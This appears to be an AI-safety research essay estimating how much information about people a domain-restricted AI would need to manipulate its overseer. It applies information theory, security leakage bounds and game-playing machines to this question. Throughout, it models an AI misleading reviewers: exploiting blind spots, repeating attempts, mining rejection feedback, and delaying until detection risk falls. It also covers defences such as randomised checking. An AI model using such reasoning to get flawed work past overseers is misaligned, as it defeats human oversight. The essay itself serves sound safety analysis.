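# How little an AI would need to know about people to manipulate its overseers

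## The question: reconstructing humanity or misleading one overseer

Developers train a domain-restricted AI only on a limited subject, such as mathematics or engineering, and not on material about people. Ordinary large language models, by contrast, learn from text that people wrote about all kinds of subjects. Several researchers have proposed the restriction as a safety measure, to make it harder for an AI system to manipulate its overseer, the person who checks its work and can approve, reject or correct it. The overseer is responsible for noticing if the system has picked up bad goals in training. A system that understood people well might prevent this by manipulating the overseer, which means changing the overseer's judgement by using a weakness in it instead of giving relevant reasons. The designers hope that a system that had never learned about people would not know what the weaknesses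 are.

One early version is *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment. It describes an AI that is extremely good with material objects and technology, but whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. One aim is to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers. In a later version, called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for looking inside it to check that it is not thinking about anything else. This literature uses the broader term "human model" for any representation inside a system that helps it predict what people will think, approve or do. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argued that AI safety research should put more effort into systems without human models. It said that hiding activity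 from people, or manipulating them outright, is "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans".

Some work from 2026 proposes similar ideas, mostly for other reasons. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes language models that cover a single technical field, and treats their inability to handle anything else as desirable because it reduces confident wrong answers. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call curating and filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model once its weights are public. They are concerned with weapons and abuse material, not psychology. The closest idea is in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which offers a template for safety cases, the arguments developers use to try to show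 that a system is safe. The template includes a "knowledge-limited" claim that a model can neither access nor infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain.

Developers can control what an AI reads about people by choosing its data, but it is harder to prevent the AI from inferring things about them. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even highly abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Whether this matters depends on what the AI would need to know. A full picture of humanity, including its languages, history and psychology, takes far more information than theorems and circuit diagrams are likely to reveal, which is one argument for restricting the data. But an AI with a bad goal might only need one reviewer to miss one flaw, and a few facts about how reviewers commonly go wrong could be enough for that.

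### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published the short story *That Alien Message* in 2008 as an argument about how much a mind can learn from very little data. In the story, the average human IQ is 140. One night, the stars begin to change, with one star each second becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People read these changes as a binary signal, which stops after about a month and a half, having delivered 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

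The signal nearly repeats at regular intervals, which lets people work out that it is a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits per cell. After years of analysis, two theories remain. Either the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that update by fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the noise, researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. Comparing the two pictures shows how the objects move. The third picture requires a major revision of the physics, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

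Millennia later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles making signs, apparently to teach the viewers a word for "rock". The humans conclude that the senders are not very bright and that their own universe is a simulation running on one of the senders' computers. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures could have evolved, guess at how they think, and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out. Part of the plan is to look stupid. When the senders at last explain how to reply, the humans use the conversation to learn more about them and persuade them to grant Internet access, then build machines in the senders' world. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders.

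Yudkowsky makes two separate claims here. One is that a capable enough mind can infer a great deal from little data. Outside the fiction, he makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence that updated its beliefs correctly on everything it saw would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. The other is that a partial picture of the senders was enough for the humans to persuade them. The humans have a rough idea of how such minds work, but no complete theory of the senders' physics and almost no knowledge of their history.

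The story gives much less support to the claim about persuasion. The persuasion succeeds because Yudkowsky chose to write the senders as slow and dim. The humans also have a fair amount of data. At one picture a decade, two thousand years would bring 200 pictures, or about 840 million bits, though the pictures are highly repetitive. The humans also get to talk with their targets before asking for anything important. And they start with a theory of evolution and lifelong experience of being minds, which an AI trained on mathematics would not have.

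His point about limits holds up better, and it doesn't depend on the aliens. Yudkowsky was answering people who object that there is a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees that there is one, since an additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version. But he disputes the size of the limit. Reaching it would require testing every hypothesis that a computer could run, weighted by simplicity, against the data (Solomonoff induction), and his fictional civilisation comes nowhere near that. He complains that people hear "bounded" and assume the bound is modest, and gives the example of a supernova, whose power is also bounded but far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

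The same could happen with a domain-restricted AI. Suppose its training set has a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each reveals on average a thousandth of a bit of new information about the people who wrote it. The total is a million bits. Even a correct proof that the total can never be higher would offer no reassurance if a hundred bits were enough to mislead a reviewer. But real systems may extract only a small part of the available information, and Yudkowsky would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently. The limit therefore does little to show whether the AI could or couldn't mislead a reviewer, and estimating how much information that would take requires other evidence.

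### Bits, entropy and shared information

A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. It takes one bit to specify whether a fair coin came up heads. It takes three to specify which of eight equally likely reviewers will read a report, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will identify the reviewer.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to resolve an uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If a reviewer reads the appendix of one report in ten, the entropy of whether they will read the next appendix is 0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9), or about 0.47 bits. This is less than one bit because the reviewer will probably skip it.

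Conditional information is the number of extra bits a system needs when it already has some specified knowledge. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) tre...ats English as a string of 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The next symbol carries 4.03 bits for someone who knows only how common each symbol is, and 3.32 bits for someone who also knows the symbol just before it.

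Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one thing from knowing another. In Shannon's example, it is the difference between the two figures, so knowing a symbol gives you about 0.71 bits about the next one. Mutual information can be very small without being zero. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured it between single characters in a large collection of web pages and still found traces when the characters were thousands of places apart. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if developers make mistakes in building an advanced AI, people are better off when the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences is low.

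### A language, a genome and a sentence

Nobody has measured how many bits a full picture of humanity would take, but researchers have estimated some parts of it. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an average English-speaking adult has learned about the language. At each level, from speech sounds up to grammar, they subtracted the learner's estimated entropy after learning from the entropy before. Their best guess is about 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Word meanings account for about 12 million of those bits (40,000 words at 300 bits each), and grammar for only about 700.

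These figures are deliberately rough, accurate to an order of magnitude. Mollica and Piantadosi also left out some of the knowledge that matters most for dealing with people, such as how speakers use context to convey meaning and what particular speakers are like, because they saw no good way to count it. They do cite an older estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person holds around a billion bits of usable information in memory.

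The human genome is a similar size. It has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, before compression. It contains the instructions for growing one human body, but no record of what people have thought or done.

The other side of the comparison is the number of bits needed to state a common bias, such as "People tend to rate a claim as more likely to be true when they have already heard it several times." That sentence is 100 characters long, including spaces and the full stop.

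To estimate the entropy of text, Shannon had a person read part of an unfamiliar passage and guess the next character, guessing again after each mistake, and he counted the attempts. When the person knew the preceding 100 characters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From counts like these, Shannon derived bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for the entropy with about 100 characters of context. At one bit per character, the sentence about repeated claims carries roughly 100 bits.

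Later measurements agree with Shannon's. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a 2019 online guessing experiment that found about 1.22 bits per character for English. Language models can now replace people in this game because they give a probability for every possible next token. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran one on 925 short stories and got the equivalent of about one bit per character. Scheibner and colleagues tested four models on web text. Their results at 100 characters are within Shannon's bounds, and the figure keeps falling slowly as the models see more of the text, up to about 10,000 characters.

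One bit per character is a little low for a sentence that stands alone, because its opening letters are harder to guess. Shannon also published bounds for readers who have seen only a few characters. Adding these up for the first fifteen characters gives between 23 and 37 bits, and even on the least favourable reading of his numbers, the whole sentence stays under about 220 bits. This correction is small compared with the other quantities. One speaker's knowledge of English is 125,000 times larger than a 100-bit sentence, and the raw genome is 60 million times larger.

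### Who is reading the sentence

That comparison leaves out what the players of the guessing game already knew. They did well because, as Shannon noted, anyone who speaks a language has an "enormous knowledge" of its statistics without being aware of it. He illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a dash replaces every letter that the player guessed correctly at the first try. In his example, 89 of 129 letters became dashes. The text with dashes still contains all the information of the original, but recovering the original requires an identical twin of the player, who will make the same guesses in the same places. The count of bits measures only the message, so it doesn't include the twin's knowledge of English.

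Scheibner and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a note on methods. A general-purpose compression program starts with no knowledge of the language and builds its model as it reads, whereas a language model has already learned the language. They think the language model better captures what people usually mean by the entropy of English. A domain-restricted AI would be closer to the compression program.

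So consider a reader with no English at all. If all 27 symbols are equally likely, each carries 4.75 bits, and the sentence costs 475 bits instead of 100. At the end of it the reader has a string of symbols and no idea what it is about. Understanding it takes the meanings of its 19 different words, which at Mollica and Piantadosi's 300 bits per word adds about 5,700 bits. Even this assumes a reader who already has a stock of possible meanings, with people and beliefs somewhere among them, and only has to learn which word goes with which. A reader who had to acquire the whole language first would need the 12.5 million bits. (The genome has the same catch. It is compact only for a living cell that can carry out its instructions.)

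How much a system can do with new information about people depends on what it already knows, which counts in favour of ignorance as a safeguard. A system that has read much of the Internet could use a hundred bits about human bias, but those bits might be useless to one that has only seen algebra. Any estimate should therefore state how many bits a system needs beyond what it already knows.

The answer can also be far below a hundred bits, because a system can use a bias without being able to state it in English. Suppose a mathematics AI could present a flawed proof in eight ways, and a certain reviewer tends to accept one of them. If all eight look equally promising at the start, three bits are enough to identify that one, and the system needs no concept of a person to use them.

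Technical training may supply some of the rest. Game theory and the study of search under limited time belong to mathematics and computer science, and both can be taught without mentioning human beings. A system that knew them could expect any checker short of time to check some parts of a proof less carefully than others. If the system considered a thousand possible weaknesses in its reviewer equally likely, it would need about ten bits of information to identify the right one, but only two if general principles had already narrowed the thousand to four.

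## How far a few bits can raise the chance of success

Ten bits can pick one weakness out of a thousand, but an AI might have only five of them, or it might find a way to get more out of each bit. Two fields have worked out how much an observation can help: control theory, which studies devices that steer other systems, and a branch of computer security that measures how much a program reveals about a secret.

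### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied controllers, such as thermostats, that act on something whose state is uncertain. They measured performance by entropy, so a controller does well if there is less uncertainty about the state after it acts than before. Some controllers act without looking at the state, and others look first. *Proof Explained*, a later guide to the theorem, calls these blind and sighted. The theorem limits how much better the sighted kind can do:

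ΔH(sighted) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(sighted) is the entropy a sighted controller removes, ΔH(blind) is the most any blind controller could remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state X and the controller's action C. Each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their simplest example is a system with a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a controller can only leave alone or flip. Whatever a blind controller does, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends up as 0. It has gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty. If another action set the bit to 0 regardless of its value, a blind controller could use that, and seeing the bit would give no advantage.

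In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd added a version in which the controller's sensor is sometimes wrong. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits. The controller then gets a 0 nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The reduction in uncertainty is again exactly equal to the information the controller gathered.

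The proof sorts the occasions by the controller's action. Whenever the controller flipped the bit, it did what a blind controller that always flips would have done, but with a different mix of starting states. Within each group, it can't remove more uncertainty than the best blind controller could. Any further reduction comes from the sorting, which removes I(X; C) bits, and putting the groups back together can't remove any more.

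The term for the blind controller is the most that a blind controller could achieve from any starting point, including ones more favourable than the situation at hand. A game in *Proof Explained* shows why this matters. A computer holds a secret string of five binary digits, and the controller enters a string of its own. If the two match, the result is 00000; otherwise it is one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be 11111 or 01111, which is one bit of uncertainty. A controller that knows the secret can always get 00000, and so removes that bit. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, which raises the uncertainty to about 3.5 bits.

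In that situation, one bit of information made a difference of 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because it measures the gain against the best a blind controller can do from any starting point. In this game, the best it can do is break even, which happens when there is no doubt about the secret to begin with. One bit of information can therefore add more than one bit to what a blind controller would have managed in the same position.

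A more basic problem with applying the theorem to overseers is that entropy does not depend on which state results. An AI that always submitted obvious nonsense could be sure of being rejected without knowing anything about the overseer, and by this measure it would have perfect control.

### A million bits behind a password

In 2023 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posed the question in a form that does depend on the system's goal. A system is given a random goal and acts on it, and its optimisation is measured by how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. If the system can bring about any of eight outcomes on demand, the outcome shows which of eight goals it had, and this counts as three bits of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that observing N bits lets a system perform at most N additional bits of optimisation. The one-bit example fits the conjecture,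 since a system that can't see the bit has no influence over its final value, and one that can see it can produce a 0 or a 1 as required.

The conjecture turned out to be false. Building on a commenter's attempts, Wentworth found a counterexample in which a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the channel delivers zeros. A sender who doesn't know the password has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, about one in a thousand trillion, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. A sender who has observed the password's 50 bits gets the whole message through, so those 50 bits add about a million bits of optimisation.

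This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because a sender without the password can already make the output perfectly predictable by sending a message of zeros, which comes out as zeros whether or not the password is right. The entropy of the output is then zero, so learning the password can't reduce it further. But the password does raise the number of outcomes the sender can choose between, from practically one to 2 to the power of a million. The theorem limits how much uncertainty about the state a controller can remove, whichever state results, but not how many chosen outcomes the system can reach, which is what Wentworth's measure counts.

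One commenter felt that the counterexample was something of a cheat, because locks are artificial. If the world in general worked like a lock, short formulas would produce enormous effects, as in magic. Another reply pointed out that a little knowledge often does have large effects. For example, it takes very few bits to name the right catalyst for the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. In response, it was argued that such facts concern the laws of nature, and that people could state them so briefly only after many experiments. A later post concluded that a single bit can have an unlimited effect, but only in a world already arranged to give it that effect.

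People do build locks into oversight. If a company requires a reviewer's approval before it releases a system, that one decision can give the system access to users, money and computers, which it could then use in many ways. So the objection that the world is rarely built like a lock has less force here than it does in physics. The counterexample shows that we can't assume an AI would do little damage just because it knows little about its overseers. We would have to calculate separately how likely the AI is to get the approval.

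### The limit on the chance of success

In that calculation, success means that the overseer accepts something they should have rejected. Let p be the base success rate, which is the chance that the best fixed strategy succeeds before the system has learned anything specific about the overseer. If the system then makes an observation with at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes, such as the answers to k yes-or-no questions, its chance of success is at most p × 2ᵏ, and never more than 1.

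To see why, imagine a second system that can't make the observation. It picks one of the 2ᵏ possible results at random and does what the informed system would do on seeing that result. It will pick the true result one time in 2ᵏ, and will then do just as well as the informed system. Its chance of success is therefore at least the informed system's chance divided by 2ᵏ. But it has no information about the overseer, so its chance can't exceed p. The informed system's chance therefore can't exceed p × 2ᵏ, so a system needs at least log₂(1/p) bits to be certain of success.

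The same argument takes one line of algebra. Let q(x) be the probability that the overseer is of type x, r(y|x) the probability of observing y with such an overseer, a(y) the strategy that the system chooses after observing y, and s(a, x) the chance that strategy a works on type x. Then

chance of success = Σ_y Σ_x q(x) r(y|x) s(a(y), x) ≤ Σ_y Σ_x q(x) s(a(y), x) ≤ 2ᵏ × p

The first inequality holds because r(y|x) is at most 1. The second holds because there are at most 2ᵏ values of y, and no fixed strategy succeeds with probability greater than p. The argument assumes that making the observation doesn't affect the overseer. If a system asks its reviewer which pages they usually skip, for example, the reviewer may start reading more carefully.

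The bound comes from quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security mentioned above. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), researchers in this field first measured leaks by mutual information. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued that this measure gives poor guarantees against an attacker who has one chance to guess a secret. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, works through Smith's comparison of two programs that each take a 64-bit secret, with all values equally likely. The "divisibility" program prints the secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. The "last digits" program always prints the secret's final nine bits.

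The two programs leak similar amounts of mutual information, about 8.2 bits for the divisibility program and 9 for the last-digits program, but they give an attacker very different chances of learning the whole secret. The divisibility program's output reveals the entire secret one time in eight. The last-digits program leaves 55 bits unknown, which the attacker has a 2⁻⁵⁵ chance of guessing.

For this reason, k has to reflect the number of possible observations, not the average information they provide. The divisibility program has about 2⁶¹ possible outputs, so k is about 61, and 2⁻⁶⁴ × 2⁶¹ gives the correct answer of one in eight. Using the average of 8.2 bits for k would give a limit that is far too low. An argument that an AI is safe because its data reveals very little about overseers on average could contain the same mistake, since the average can be low even if the data occasionally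 reveals everything.

When observations are unreliable, a tighter bound replaces 2ᵏ with a sum over the possible observations. Each observation contributes its highest probability under any type of overseer. For the sensor with a 10% error rate, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is exactly the factor by which the sensor raises the chance of ending up with a 0, from 50% to 90%.

Smith's original analysis covered an attacker who has to guess the whole secret. In 2012 Smith and three co-authors generalised it with "gain functions", which assign a score from 0 to 1 to every combination of a guess and a secret. The score can be the chance that a particular strategy misleads a particular overseer. They proved, in what they called the Miracle theorem, that an observation can't multiply the expected score by more than the total just described, whatever the gain function and whatever the attacker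 believed beforehand.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that is close to the question about overseers. A database holds 1,000 users' passwords, each 10 bits long, and a program reveals the password of one user at random. This leak multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1,024, whether the attacker needs every password or just any one of them. The chance of getting every password rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless, while the chance of getting into any one account rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

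An AI trying to mislead an overseer is more like an attacker who needs only one account, and the size of the full database doesn't stop that attack.

Alvim and colleagues also considered indirect leaks, where a program reveals something about one piece of data and the attacker knows that this data is correlated with the secret. They proved that the same limit applies however strong the correlation is. A domain-restricted AI would be in the attacker's position if it learned about people from the technical texts they wrote. But a large training set could have turned out in so many different ways that the limit is too high to rule out practically anything. The limit is only useful when the system sees something narrow, such as a short series of approvals and rejections, which training on human feedback can also supply.

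Part of Wentworth's conjecture also follows from the bound. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring an achievement by how unlikely it is that a random outcome would be at least as good. A one-in-a-million outcome represents about 20 bits of optimisation, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If we measure from the best fixed strategy instead of a random outcome, raising the chance of success from p to p × 2ᵏ counts as k bits. So for any single goal, k bits of observation add at most k bits of optimisation. In the password example, 50 bits of observation raise the chance of delivering one particular message from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1, which is 50 bits of optimisation. The million comes from counting all the other messages that the sender could have delivered.

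### Three overseers

How much the system's ignorance protects its overseers depends heavily on p. Suppose one overseer reads only one of a report's two appendices, and the system doesn't know which. It can put a flaw in either and succeed half the time. A second overseer always misses one kind of error, but it could be any of a thousand equally likely kinds. A third approves flawed work only if it comes with a secret 50-bit code, like the password in Wentworth's example.

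| Overseer | Base success rate | Bits needed for certainty | Highest chance with 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one of two appendices | 1/2 | 1 | 100% |
| Misses one kind of error in a thousand | 1/1000 | about 10 | 3.2% |
| Requires a 50-bit code | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 50 | about 1 in 35 trillion |

A system's ignorance hardly protects the overseer who reads one appendix, because a system that knew nothing would still succeed half the time. Perfect knowledge could only double that chance. Against the 50-bit code, a system that had learned 40 bits would still have only about one chance in a thousand. Each further bit can double the chance, so most of the gain comes from the last few bits, and the final bit alone takes it from 50% to 100%.

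The base success rate p reflects everything the system already knows about people in general, so general principles that narrow the thousand weaknesses to four would raise p to 1/4. Restricting the training data might keep p lower by hiding the overseer's weakness from the system, but the weakness would still be there. If the overseer had no weakness that any available strategy could exploit, p would be zero, and no amount of information would help.

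The bound is the minimum number of bits a system needs, but having that many doesn't guarantee success. The bits have to be relevant, and ten bits about where a reviewer went to school may reveal nothing about which errors they miss. The system also has to act on the information correctly. In the five-digit guessing game, a controller that saw the entire secret and entered the opposite digit in every position would never win, even though its action would share five bits with the secret.

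A system may also have the information but be unable to extract it. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a reviewer's past decisions might contain enough information to identify their blind spot, but a system with limited time or ability might still fail to find it. The bound doesn't include limits on computation, so real systems may fall well short of it.

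A system that had to act as well as possible in many different circumstances would need more information. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026), which extends work begun by Touchette and Lloyd, shows that an optimal policy for an environment with n states and m actions contains n log₂ m bits about that environment, if all environments of that size are equally likely beforehand. For a review process with 20 states and eight actions, this is 60 bits. A realistic description of a person would have far more than 20 states, but a system that needs only one approval doesn't have to act optimally in all of them.

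People could also use the bound in reverse, to calculate the least a system must know. If the base success rate is 1 in 1,000 and a system succeeds half the time on its first attempt, it must have had at least log₂(500), or about 9, bits of information about the overseer. It may have used more. *Proof Explained* does a similar calculation with the Touchette-Lloyd theorem for a controller that can see four of the five secret digits, in a version of the game where a wrong guess leaves the secret unchanged. The controller uses four bits, but the drop in entropy proves only that it has at least 1.17 bits.

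### Attempts instead of knowledge

All of this assumes that the system gets one attempt. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for the number of trials. If a system with no information about its overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

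Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, though it might be reasonable if each attempt goes to a different overseer. With a single overseer whose weakness never changes, repeating a failed strategy would achieve nothing, and trying a different one each time would work better. If exactly one of a thousand strategies works, the system will find it after about 500 attempts on average, and by the thousandth at the latest.

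Making n attempts multiplies the chance of success by at most n, so the attempts can replace at most log₂(n) bits of knowledge. A thousand attempts can replace up to ten bits. An AI can also combine attempts with knowledge, which limits its chance of success to n × p × 2ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds without the knowledge and k is the number of bits. For example, five bits could narrow a thousand strategies to 32 or fewer, and 32 attempts would be enough to try them all.

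This helps much less against the 50-bit code, where an even chance of success would take about 780 trillion independent guesses. Making that many guesses would take about 25 years on a computer that accepted a million a second, and human reviewers read reports much more slowly than that.

The system needs far fewer guesses if a failed attempt gives it a hint. Suppose the overseer's computer checks the 50-bit code in five blocks of ten bits and reports whether each block is right before asking for the next. The system then needs at most 1,024 guesses per block, or 5,120 in all. A reviewer who explains exactly why they rejected a report may give away information in the same way, although honest systems need those explanations to improve.

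The overseer can learn from failed attempts too. If they notice every failure and shut the system down after the first, the system is back to a single attempt with chance p. If they notice each failure with probability d, and the system otherwise keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the overseer has a 10% chance of noticing each failure, the system has about a 1% chance of succeeding before it is noticed, however many attempts it can make. If the overseer notices only one failure in a thousand, that chance rises to 50%. An overseer who responds to a failure by changing what they check, perhaps at random, could also make the system's earlier attempts less informative.

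Knowledge about overseers is more valuable to the system when someone might notice its failed attempts, because it can then no longer rely on repetition. Learning five useful bits about each overseer before each attempt could raise its chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 3.2%. With the same 10% chance that someone notices each failure, its chance of succeeding before anyone catches it rises from about 1% to 25%. With all ten bits it could succeed at the first attempt, so there would be no failure to notice.

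## Games against people: how much a machine needs to know about its opponent

Games let us compare these limits with what machines have achieved against people, because the rules define success and the players leave a record of every move. In matching pennies, one of the simplest games, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A machine that knows nothing about its opponent wins half the time, so the base success rate is 1/2. One reliable bit about the opponent's next choice would let it win every time.

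### Shannon's machine

In 1953, Claude Shannon described a machine that played a version of this game against people at Bell Labs. The player moved a lever left or right, and the machine scored a point if it had predicted the move correctly. Otherwise, the player scored. According to Shannon's explanation, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine tracked whether the player had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether the player had changed sides between them. That makes eight possible situations, such as winning, playing the same side again and losing.

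For each of eight situations, the machine stored what the player had done next on the last two occasions, using one bit per occasion to record whether they switched sides or stayed. These 16 bits were all the information the machine had about its opponent's habits.

Suppose the player goes left and wins, then goes left again and loses. The machine looks up what the player did the last two times they won, stayed and lost. If they switched both times, it predicts another switch, to the right. If they stayed both times, it predicts left, and if they did one of each, it picks at random. If they switched both times before but stay on the left this time, the player scores. The two bits for this situation then record one switch and one stay, so the machine's next prediction there will be random.

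Two bits can't hold much detail about a habit. If a player switches 60% of the time in some situation, the stored bits will record two switches 36% of the time, two stays 16% of the time, and one of each the other 48%. The machine will then predict correctly 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a machine that knew the habit. If the player switches 90% of the time, the machine will predict correctly 82% of the time.

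Shannon's machine simplified an earlier one by his colleague David Hagelbarger. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggested that the telephone industry could use computers that adapt to customers' changing needs. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs. Like Shannon's machine, Hagelbarger's distinguished eight situations, but it defined them by its own wins and changes instead of the player's. For each situation, it kept a count, between −3 and +3, of how often staying would have beaten switching, and recorded how many of its last two plays there it had won. After two wins it always followed the count, after one win it usually did, and after two losses it played at random. This takes about 35 bits, more than twice as many as Shannon's machine used.

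An umpire machine connected the two for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues recreated both machines in software and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. They also wrote a program that could look further back for repeated patterns, and it beat Shannon's design by 57.3 to 42.7. So extra memory can help, although Hagelbarger's machine had more memory than Shannon's and lost.

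Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of its 9,795 plays against people (53.3%), according to Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*. A fair coin would do this well over so many plays less than once in a billion attempts, so the machine had certainly found something predictable in how people played. But its predictions carried only about 0.003 bits of information about each two-way choice.

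The accounts of Shannon's machine are less exact. Poole writes in *Book review*, a review of a book on prediction by William Poundstone, that the machine "beat all comers". In Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), Poundstone names one exception, Shannon himself.

The figure of 16 bits leaves out Shannon's choice of what to record, just as the 100-bit figure for the sentence about repeated claims left out the reader's knowledge of English. A machine that recorded the weather instead would have predicted the player's choices no better than chance. If Shannon had needed to pick three yes-or-no facts from a list of a hundred equally promising ones, there would have been 161,700 possible choices. Specifying the right one would take about 17 bits, slightly more than the machine's whole memory.

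However, Shannon may not have needed to know much about people to make that choice. Two plays, with two players and two options each, can go in 16 ways. If left and right are interchangeable, only eight of these are distinct, and they are Shannon's eight situations. A designer who had never met a person could have written the same list by starting with the shortest histories, and would only have had to guess that players repeat themselves and react to what has just happened.

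Tian and colleagues built more psychology into their program, which assumes that players reason about each other in levels. A player at the lowest level expects the opponent to repeat their last move, a player at the next level expects the opponent to reason at the lowest level, and so on. With only two options, the moves start to repeat after four levels. The program estimates the player's current level, along with four probabilities that describe how the level changes after wins and losses. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

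### How long it takes to find a habit

Shannon's machine acted on a pattern after seeing it twice, which is far too little evidence to be confident that the pattern is real. Suppose a statistician wants to tell a player who switches 60% of the time from one who switches at random. They accept a 5% chance of seeing a habit in a player who has none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of plays they need is about

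n = ((1.645 × 0.50 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 152

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard cut-offs for those two chances, 0.50 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single play without and with the habit, and 0.10 is the difference between 60% and 50%. If the player has a separate habit in each of Shannon's eight situations, and the situations come up equally often, finding them all would take about 1,200 plays. Stronger habits take far fewer plays to find, about 15 for an 80% habit.

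The machine could act sooner because a wrong guess did it little harm. It had to guess on every play, and a guess based on weak evidence was at worst about as good as a random one. An AI that might be shut down after one failed attempt at deception would have a reason to wait for better evidence. If its reviewer made one relevant decision a day, 150 observations would take five months. The wait would be shorter if several reviewers shared the habit, or if the AI could study people's past decisions.

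The player can also remove the habit by tossing a fair coin before each play and moving the lever accordingly. Every prediction then has exactly a 50% chance of being right, whatever the machine has stored and however sophisticated its method, because past moves contain no information about the next one. The coin is only a defence, since it also stops the player from winning more than half the time.

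Few people can mix strategies in a perfectly random way in their heads. "Most people just can't," the poker professional Darren Elias said. An overseer could instead use a coin or a computer to decide which pages of a report to read.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors adds a third option, so a program choosing at random would win only about one round in three. In a 2020 experiment, 52 people each played 300 rounds against a program that combined several simple predictors. Each predictor used a different number of past moves, and the program followed whichever had done best in the last few rounds. It beat more than 95% of its opponents.

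More recent work uses AI to search for the predictors. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, started with records of 129,087 choices that 411 people made against 15 simple bots. They collected similar records for four language models from Google and OpenAI. AlphaEvolve, an AI system, then wrote short Python programs to predict each kind of player's next move. It repeatedly modified the more successful programs, scoring them on how well they predicted moves not used to fit them and how easy the code was to understand.

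The results show that a short program can describe what many people have in common. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the research, reports that the program for people kept track of how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for three of the language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1) also kept track of which moves tended to follow which. These three models won more often than people did, probably because they tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way. The program for people also predicted the models less accurately than the models' own programs did. It scored 0.476 when predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.507 for Gemini's own program and 0.333 for random guessing.

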